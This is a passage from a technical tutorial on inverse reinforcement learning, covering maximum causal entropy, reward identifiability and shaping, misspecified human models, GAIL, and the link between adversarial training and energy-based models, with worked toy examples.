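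$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau))\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

They reached this formula by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues later derived it without that assumption. The formula gives the distribution closest in KL divergence to the environment's dynamics among those that match the features. A pretrained language model can replace the dynamics, and the same formula then shifts the model's output towards chosen targets.

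The formula has a flaw that a simple choice exposes. An agent can take a sure 0 or a fair gamble that pays +2 or −2. Both have an expected return of 0, but the totals in the formula are

$$\text{gamble: } \tfrac{1}{2}e^{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2} = 3.76, \qquad \text{sure thing: } e^0 = 1$$

so the agent gambles 3.76/4.76, or 79%, of the time. The distribution also has the gamble paying off 98% of the time, although the odds are even. The error carries over to reward inference. If a demonstrator gambled exactly half the time and the payoffs were known, the fit would have to invent a penalty of about 1.32 for gambling.

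*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) explains that the formula assumes a demonstrator who can steer the environment towards any high-reward trajectory. Its RiskyPath task tests for this error. The agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe two-step path, or take a shortcut with an equal chance of reaching the goal or a state worth −100. An algorithm that handles chance incorrectly may infer a reward that favours the shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) identifies the same problem in a related family of methods and fixes it by holding the outcome probabilities at their true values.

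Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the quantity to maximise. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The entropy of a whole trajectory is this quantity plus the randomness of the environment's outcomes, so maximising it rewards an agent for seeking out uncertain results. Maximising causal entropy with the same feature constraints gives a policy that can be computed backwards from the last step:

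$$Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

The older backward pass averages the exponentials $Z_{s'}$ over the possible next states, so a lucky outcome dominates the average. The newer one averages their logarithms. The gamble is then worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0$, the same as the sure thing, and the agent picks each option half the time.

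The gradient is still the demonstrated features minus the predicted ones, and Ziebart and colleagues prove that the causal version keeps the guarantee on worst-case log loss. They tested it on five noisy demonstrations of hovering with a simulated helicopter. No reward would have made those demonstrations optimal, and a controller from maximum-margin planning performed poorly. The optimal controller for the reward learned by the causal method did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. Extensions still use the causal version. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents.

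*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that maximum-entropy and maximum-causal-entropy IRL are identical if every action has a single outcome. That condition holds when a language model writes a response, but the distinction matters again once the trajectory includes a user's replies or web search results.

Economists derived the same model from different assumptions. In *dynamic discrete choice*, a decision-maker always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a private random shock that the researcher can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of an agent that maximises reward plus entropy. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two models from data on states and actions, however much they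 collect. For example, a demonstrator who answers ba one time in ten may be choosing at random, or may answer ba only when the unseen shock makes it the best choice.

### Estimating the partition function

The passes require a model of the environment and few enough states to enumerate. Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so their states can't be enumerated, and text has too many possible continuations. With the 128,000-token vocabulary that Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The passes save work when many paths run through the same state, which never happens in text.

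Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call the partition function the main computational challenge of the method. They estimate it by *importance sampling*, which draws $M$ trajectories from some other distribution $q$ and corrects for how likely $q$ was to produce each one:

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

In the fit to the count of a, suppose that $q$ gives each response a probability of 0.25. A sampled aa then contributes 7.32, ab or ba contributes 5.41, and bb contributes 4.00. These average to the true value of 5.54, but a single sample can be far from it. If $q$ were the fitted distribution, every sample would contribute exactly 5.54, so the best distribution to sample from is the one that the method is meant to learn.

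Guided cost learning improves the reward and the sampling distribution together. In each round, the robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm adds the new trajectories to the earlier samples. It uses these samples and the demonstrations to update a neural-network reward, then improves the policy on the new reward. The better policy produces more useful samples for the next round. The objective often became unbounded unless the researchers included demonstrations among the samples in each small batch. They also penalised abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory. For longer text, importance weights become too uneven to give reliable estimates.

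The researchers tested the method on a two-armed PR2 robot by guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. In one task the robot placed a dish in a rack, and in the other it poured almonds into a cup it had to locate by camera. A cost function they wrote by hand for the dish task made the robot crack a plate. They compared the method with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed sampling distribution.

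| Task | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the reward | New policy trained on the saved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column shows the results for reward recovery. The saved dish reward worked for new rack positions, but the saved pouring reward often failed when the cup moved. Finn and colleagues suggest that the pouring reward explained the demonstrations only near the trajectories the robot had sampled. The robot could still pour into a cup in a new position if the method kept updating the reward while training the policy there. For tasks like this, they recommend keeping the policy and discarding the reward. The method is then used to reproduce behaviour, even though it also learns a reward.

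### How many demonstrations are enough

Earlier bounds on the error of inverse reinforcement learning shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so 100 times as many demonstrations make it 100 times smaller instead of 10.

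They study the *min-max* form of the method:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return under } r] + \beta H(\pi) - \text{average demonstrated return under } r\Big)$$

The inner step finds the policy that maximizes the reward plus an entropy bonus. The outer step finds the reward for which this policy outperforms the demonstrations by the smallest margin. With unlimited data, this min-max problem has the same solution as maximum likelihood. With limited data, the two still agree if outcomes are deterministic, but random outcomes introduce a term for luck, as when a demonstrator wins seven of ten fair gambles. This term can give the likelihood problem false optima, while the min-max problem stays convex.

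The $1/n$ rate applies to the forward KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectory distribution and the fitted one, in excess of the divergence under the best reward in the class. It also applies to the squared error in the reward weights, where errors count more heavily the more they change behaviour. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that the number of steps is limited, and that different weights always produce different behaviour. The demonstrator doesn't have to fit the model, and the demonstrations don't have to cover every state. For deterministic environments and a demonstrator who fits the model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

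In that favourable case, the expected KL divergence is about $d/2n$, according to classical large-sample theory. For the two-feature fit in the toy example, that is about 0.005 after 200 demonstrations. The divergence for the fit to the count of $a$ falls at the same rate, but towards 0.13 rather than zero. The results are purely theoretical, and for random environments nobody knows whether any algorithm can be both as accurate as possible and practical to compute.

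Behaviour cloning can reach the same $d/n$ rate if the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, up to normalisation, is a weighted sum of $d$ features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and behaviour cloning when the policy is simple but the reward is hard to describe. They also prove that the two methods are equivalent if the reward for each action is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the policy. By this result, supervised fine-tuning of a language model is inverse reinforcement learning with the model's log-probabilities as the reward.

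## Why behaviour does not determine the reward

The last section ended by using the logarithm of each action's probability under a policy as a reward. Training on this reward reproduces the policy, but so does training on infinitely many others, and more demonstrations don't narrow the choice. This is harmless if the only goal is to reproduce the behaviour, but it matters once circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with the economist Robert Lucas's point that people adopt new decision rules when economic policy changes. A forecaster can't predict the new rules from the old ones alone, without knowing the rewards people face.

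### What behaviour fixes

Suppose we know everything except the reward: the environment's dynamics, the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight $\beta$ on entropy, and the demonstrator's exact probability for every action in every state, none of them zero. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ included, the maximum-causal-entropy formulas from the last section become

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

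Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

We know the first term but not the value function $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can be anything. Whatever number we assign to each state, exactly one reward has those values and produces the observed policy. Two rewards that explain the same policy therefore differ only by

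$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Adding such a term is *potential shaping*, and $\Phi$ is the *potential*. Kang proves the converse, that shaping never changes the policy. The potential a step adds for the next state cancels against the potential that the next step subtracts. This leaves $Q(s,a)$ lower by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in the state, and the policy depends only on differences between actions.

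Counting also shows that behaviour does not determine the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy gives one fewer per state, $n(k-1)$ in total, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The two-token demonstrator has three states (the start, after a, and after b) and two actions, so its reward has six numbers, but its behaviour gives only three (0.6, 0.75 and 0.75).

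*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that Ramachandran and Amir's model of a noisy demonstrator leaves exactly the same ambiguity about the reward as the causal-entropy model. An optimal demonstrator reveals less, since its policy shows which actions are best but not by how much.

Behaviour also provides little information about the reward for things the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator takes every action with some probability, this affects only unreachable states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can change freely on any set of state-action pairs that the policy visits with probability zero. An optimal demonstrator leaves more of the reward undetermined. Suppose the corridor robot starts in the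 middle square and always moves right, and that the middle and last squares have rewards of 0 and 1. The robot never visits the first square, whose reward could be anything up to 1, since a higher reward would have made it worth turning left.

### Two rewards that agree until the task changes

Reward A gives the log-probability of each token as the demonstrator produces it. Reward B gives zero for the first token and the log-probability of the whole response at the end.

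| Token | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| a first | −0.51 | 0 |
| b first | −0.92 | 0 |
| a after a | −0.29 | −0.80 |
| b after a | −1.39 | −1.90 |
| a after b | −1.39 | −2.30 |
| b after b | −0.29 | −1.20 |

With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, training on either reward gives the demonstrator's policy exactly, but for different reasons at the first token. Under A, the value after either first token is $\log(0.75 + 0.25) = 0$, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward. Under B, the immediate rewards are equal, so the choice depends only on the value of what follows, which is $\log 0.6$ after a and $\log 0.4$ after b.

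If a new rule cuts responses off after one token, Reward A still gives 60% a and 40% b, but Reward B gives 50% each, because its extra reward for choosing a came with the second token. If we lower Reward A's value for opening with a by 2.6 and add 2.6 to the value of whatever token follows it, the two-token behaviour is unchanged, but the one-token split becomes 10% a and 90% b. Shifts of other sizes give other splits, so the demonstrations are consistent with any one-token split.

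Skalse and colleagues define shaping so that the potential is zero in states where the task ends, which makes shaping harmless in an unchanged task. The potential that turns A into B is 0.51 after a and 0.92 after b. The new rule ends the task in both of those states, so their potentials no longer cancel. Each complete two-token response has the same total under A and B, which matters for rewards recovered from language models.

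A convention can single out one reward function, but it doesn't add evidence. The standard convention in economics, described by Kang, assumes that the reward of one *anchor action* in each state is known. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. Once the anchor's reward is fixed, the policy determines every other reward. In the two-token example, setting b's reward to zero in every state predicts a one-token split of 33 to 67, while setting a's reward to zero instead predicts 82 to 18. The prediction is meaningful only if the reward assumed for the anchor is the demonstrator's actual reward.

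Another approach is to assume that the reward doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state from the start in the same number of steps. The approach fails if the agent leaves its starting state and can never return, because adding a constant to the rewards in that state doesn't affect any decision. This happens in text generation, where a model that has written a token can never return to the empty response.

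### Learning from two environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can narrow down the reward. If the two-token demonstrator also wrote one-token responses for the same reward, a 60 to 40 split would rule out B. It would fix the difference between the rewards for opening with a and with b. The only remaining unknowns would be one constant added to the reward for every first token and another added to the reward for every second token.

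Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two demonstrators with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each policy gives one equation per state-action pair, and the only unknowns are the two value functions. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, because each demonstrator's behaviour then fits both rewards.

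The theorem assumes that we know both policies exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) constructed a counterexample for the realistic case in which we know them only approximately. It has two actions and two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the next state is the zero-reward state with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 25%, except that one action in the zero-reward state raises it slightly.

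The demonstrators have almost no influence on what happens to them, so they act almost at random. The true reward with its sign reversed explains this behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. The two environments satisfy the formal condition for identifying the reward, no matter how small that one action's effect is. But in a third environment, where actions control the next state, the policy trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible return, which includes an entropy bonus. The reward alone can total at most 10.

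Two nearly parallel lines illustrate what goes wrong. They cross at a single point, but a small error in either line moves the crossing a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angle $\theta$ between the two environments' sets of shaping terms, ignoring the direction that only adds a constant. If the recovered reward explains both demonstrators to within $\hat\varepsilon$, then the loss in any new environment is at most

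$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large. The constants can also be enormous. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and an entropy weight of 1, one factor in the bound is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. This is a worst case, and the researchers don't know how far they can tighten it.

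One experiment recovered a reward from two demonstrators in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one square further. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each supplied between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and the recovered reward more accurate. Policies trained on that reward also did better in two new environments, one with a south wind and the other with no wind but reassigned controls.

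A single demonstrator is enough if the new environment is close to the old one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss here too, assuming that the reward has a limited size and depends only on the state and action. Without those assumptions, even small changes in the environment can cause large errors in the learned reward. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 11 for reaching x and −9 for reaching y has the same average, so it fits the demonstrations equally well. If the action always leads to x in the new environment, the learned reward is 11 instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every state-action pair whose outcome probabilities have changed, and that the error can take any value. This ambiguity does not affect which policy is optimal in the original environment.

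Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy, or other output, with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data. Most methods instead pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. The worst-case loss also shows whether the demonstrations are informative enough for the intended use. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is already robust in this sense, because its guarantee holds for every reward in the class.

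### Odd preferences or bad planning

All these results assume that we know how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour, but we don't know this for people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this mapping the *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

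The corridor robot always moves right, and many different reward functions could explain this behaviour. The last column describes an assistant that infers the reward and then tries to maximise it for the robot.

| Planner | Reward | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best plan | 1 in the last square | Takes the robot to the last square |
| Makes the worst plan | −1 in the last square | Keeps the robot out of the last square |
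| Ignores the reward and moves right | 0 everywhere | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for pressing "right" | Presses "right", even if someone has swapped the controls |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for pressing "right" | Presses "left" |

Every reward is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the full policy. Watching the robot in new environments can't distinguish a planner that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative, because the two behave identically everywhere. If nothing rules out any reward, then whatever the assistant does, there is a reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy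 could lose.

This is unsurprising, because any set of data has absurd explanations. Scientists usually exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing described. Their second premise is that the absurd pairs in the last three rows are among the simplest. The simplest pair that produces the policy has some shortest program. A few extra instructions can make that program run the planner on the reward and put the resulting policy into any one of the three absurd forms. Each absurd pair therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the simplest pair's.

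The third premise is that reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row, adds only two minus signs to the program. Choosing the simpler program therefore hardly helps to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

Both premises depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the program for the true pair could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negation, have short programs. But the result would still depend on which reasonable language is chosen. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits, which is tiny next to a description of a human being, would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. Changing from one reasonable language to another can shift program lengths by more than ten bits.

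The fourth premise is that a reasonable account of a person, one that agrees with our judgements about what is rational, is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with three arguments. First, human biases are intricate. Irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, for example, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person over time, so any particular account has to include many arbitrary choices. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

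These considerations show that the reasonable account is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which must also be long. If people's actions really come from wants and imperfect planning, a description in those terms could be that shortest program. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to generate the same behaviour and then repackage it. But the reasonable account has to specify which actions are mistakes, and a program that only reproduces the actions may not need this information. The brain may also have no separate parts for a planner and a reward, in which case the shortest program wouldn't separate them either.

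A broader objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, but an empty universe and a law that lists everything that ever happens would explain them equally well. Yet preferring simple theories works in physics. The difference is that physicists want predictions, including for experiments that nobody has run, and a theory that always predicts correctly is enough for that purpose. All five rows of the table predict the robot's actions perfectly, but they imply conflicting instructions for an assistant.

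The conclusion that behaviour alone can't identify a reward doesn't depend on the fourth premise, which remains unproven. Yet people judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't learn from observation. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning requires such assumptions too. Ng and Russell assume a perfect planner, while the Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods assume one whose mistakes are random.

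### When the assumed planner is wrong

Human mistakes are often systematic, so these assumptions are false to some degree. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how much a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward. They derive exact conditions under which each of the three standard models (optimal, noisily optimal and maximum causal entropy) still gives a sound answer for a demonstrator who doesn't fit it.

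Some errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator are mild. For example, $\beta$ multiplies the log-probabilities in the formula for the reward, so if we assume $\beta = 1$ when the truth is 2, we recover half the true reward, up to shaping, and the optimal policy in that environment doesn't change. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that other errors do more damage. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, although better models reduced them. Freedman and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic. We could instead learn the planner from data, but Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried it.

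Discounting is a common source of error. Most methods use the exponential weights $\gamma^t$, but studies of human choices fit *hyperbolic* discounting better, in which a reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $1/(1+kt)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home has a reward of 0. With $k = 1$, the full plan looks worthwhile at the start:

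$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once the person has joined, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away. The rest of the plan is now worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind will pay for the membership and never exercise.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting, and knows that going home is worth 0, can't explain joining and then going home as a failure to follow through. If the person acts optimally, doing that must be at least as good as going straight home. The observer therefore concludes that the person doesn't mind paying for a membership, or even enjoys it, and that exercise isn't worth the effort. An assistant that acts on this inferred reward might renew the membership every year.

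Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. For every other kind, Skalse and Abate prove that even with the right discount function, unlimited observations don't generally contain enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. They note that this matters when the aim is to learn what a person wants, but much less when it is to imitate them.

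## Matching behaviour with a discriminator

When the only aim is to reproduce behaviour, any reward that produces that behaviour through training is sufficient. Ho and Ermon built *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) on this observation. They worked out which policy results from recovering a reward and then training on it, and looked for a way to learn that policy directly.

### From finding a reward to matching occupancy measures

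Ho and Ermon start from the min-max form of maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and add a *regulariser* $\psi(r)$, a convex function that penalises some rewards more than others. They write the problem with costs. With rewards, it is

$$\min_r \max_\pi \;\Big( H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) + \psi(r) \Big)$$

where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The sum is the policy's expected return minus the demonstrator's.

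The expression is convex in the reward and strictly concave in the policy's occupancy measure, so the order of the two steps doesn't affect which policy comes out. Choosing the reward first, for a fixed policy, gives

$$\max_\pi \;\Big( H(\pi) - \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi)\Big), \qquad \psi^*(d) = \max_r \Big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \psi(r)\Big)$$

The reward now appears only inside $\psi^*$, which measures the mismatch between two occupancy measures. Recovering a reward and then training on it therefore gives the same policy as minimising this mismatch while keeping entropy high. The regulariser determines how the mismatch is measured:

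- If $\psi$ is constant, every reward is equally acceptable. Whenever the policy visits a state-action pair too rarely, a large enough reward on that pair makes $\psi^*$ as large as we like, so the policy has to match the demonstrator exactly. The recovered rewards are the Lagrange multipliers of these matching constraints, as the weights $\theta$ were for feature averages.
- If $\psi$ is zero for weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, and infinite for all other rewards, then $\psi^*$ is the distance between the two feature expectations. This is Abbeel and Ng's method with an entropy bonus. It works in large environments, but the policy may not imitate the demonstrator if the features are badly chosen.
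- GAIL allows any positive reward but penalises small rewards on the demonstrator's own state-action pairs, using $\psi(r) = \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[r - \log(1 - e^{-r})\right]$.

Substituting GAIL's regulariser into $\psi^*$ cancels the demonstrator's expected reward and leaves $\mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-e^{-r})] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ to maximise. Writing the reward as $r = -\log(1-D)$, with $D$ between 0 and 1, turns this into

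$$\max_D \;\Big( \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log(1 - D(s,a))\right] \Big)$$

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) Training a discriminator therefore measures the mismatch. The best achievable value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence plus a constant. This divergence is one of several ways to measure the mismatch, and it is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

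### The training loop and its results

In GAIL, the policy and the discriminator are both neural networks. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Update the discriminator so that it separates the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's more accurately.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D)$, and take one step of reinforcement learning.

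The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy. Without a limit, training can swing back and forth. In the two-token example, a policy that jumped to the highest-scoring response would soon answer only aa. The next discriminator would then classify the other three responses as the demonstrator's with certainty, and the policy would stop producing aa.

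Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average scores on the true reward, which was not used to train the imitators.

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator | Behaviour cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
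| Half-cheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,052 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

GAIL's advantage over behaviour cloning was largest when demonstrations were scarce. With 25 demonstrations of the hopper, cloning scored 3,384, close to the demonstrator's score. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on the hopper but worse than random actions on the ant, which suggests that its features suited only some tasks. The figures for the larger tasks come from many trials of a single trained policy, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

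Behaviour cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11, compared with −67 for GAIL and −43 for random actions. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's.

Unlike behaviour cloning, GAIL also needs extensive interaction with the environment during training. The humanoid policy learned from about 4,000 demonstrated state-action pairs but took 75 million simulator steps to train. Ho and Ermon note that GAIL needed about as many steps as ordinary reinforcement learning did to train the demonstrators on the true reward.

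### What the discriminator's score measures

For a single state-action pair, the discriminator's objective is $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting its derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\rho_E}{D} = \frac{\rho_\pi}{1-D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D^* = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}$$

The log-odds of the best discriminator are therefore the logarithm of the *density ratio*, which is how often the demonstrator visits the pair divided by how often the policy does. The ratio splits into two parts:

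$$\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} + \log\frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Like the last term, behaviour cloning compares only actions. The other term rewards the policy for reaching states that the demonstrator visits more often than the policy does, so a robot that has drifted off course is rewarded for returning.

In the response view of the two-token example, the densities are the response probabilities. The table shows the best discriminator's log-odds against three policies: one that gives all four responses equal probability, one halfway between that policy and the demonstrator, and one that matches the demonstrator.

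| Response | Against the uniform policy | Against the halfway policy | Against the matched policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ab | −0.51 | −0.29 | 0 |
| ba | −0.92 | −0.56 | 0 |
| bb | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |

Adding 0.92 to every score against the uniform policy gives exactly the reward recovered in the first section. As the policy improves, the scores shrink, and at a perfect match $D$ is 0.5 for every response. GAIL's own reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is then 0.69 for every response, so it doesn't distinguish between responses either.

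Suppose we save the scores from each stage and use them to train a new policy, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference. The scores from the first stage produce the demonstrator's policy, which answers aa 45% of the time. Those from the halfway stage produce a policy that does so 35% of the time, and those from the perfect match leave the new policy at 25%, where it started. GAIL's final discriminator is therefore less useful as a reward when GAIL works better.

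One way to keep a useful score is to compare the demonstrations with a fixed policy. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do this for image generators in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. They train a discriminator to separate real images from those of a frozen base model, and use its log-odds as a fixed reward with a KL penalty towards that model. By the formula for $\pi^*$, a penalty weight of 1 cancels the base model's probabilities and leaves the distribution of the real images. For one generator, a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 9.38 to 2.62. The discriminator's only input is the features that a pretrained network extracts, so training corrects only differences that appear in those features.

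With few demonstrations, a perfect discriminator would cause the same problem as exact matching, because the policy would learn to produce only responses found in the data. GAIL can avoid this only because its discriminator, a neural network trained for a limited time, tends to give similar scores to similar inputs.

### Keeping the reward separate from the policy

GAIL uses the training loop of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a discriminator can't distinguish from real data. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that a small change to the discriminator turns this loop into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

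An *energy-based model* gives each item an energy and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of minus that energy. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case in which the items are trajectories and the energy is the return with its sign reversed. The change is to supply the discriminator with the policy's own probability $q(\tau)$ for each trajectory, so that it has to learn only the return $R(\tau)$ and the constant $Z$:

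$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}$$

Finn and colleagues prove that the best $Z$ for this discriminator is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. With that $Z$, the discriminator's gradient is the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood. The discriminator's log-odds are $R(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$, so a policy trained on them maximises return plus entropy. The procedure is therefore equivalent to guided cost learning.

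Unlike GAIL's discriminator, this one retains a reward after the policy has matched the demonstrator. In the two-token example, the log-odds still fall to zero, but $R - \log Z$ stays at −0.80 for aa, −1.90 for ab, −2.30 for ba and −1.20 for bb. These values are the logarithms of the demonstrator's probabilities, and they do not depend on the policy because the formula accounts for the policy's probability separately.

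The method requires a policy whose probabilities are easy to compute. But we could also train such a policy by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations directly, as behaviour cloning does. Finn and colleagues argue that adversarial training can still produce more realistic samples when the policy is too simple to represent everything the demonstrator does.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

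Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to turn this idea into a practical method that would imitate the demonstrator and recover a transferable reward. They found that a discriminator for whole trajectories overfits and gives the policy a poor signal, so they applied the formula to single steps:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

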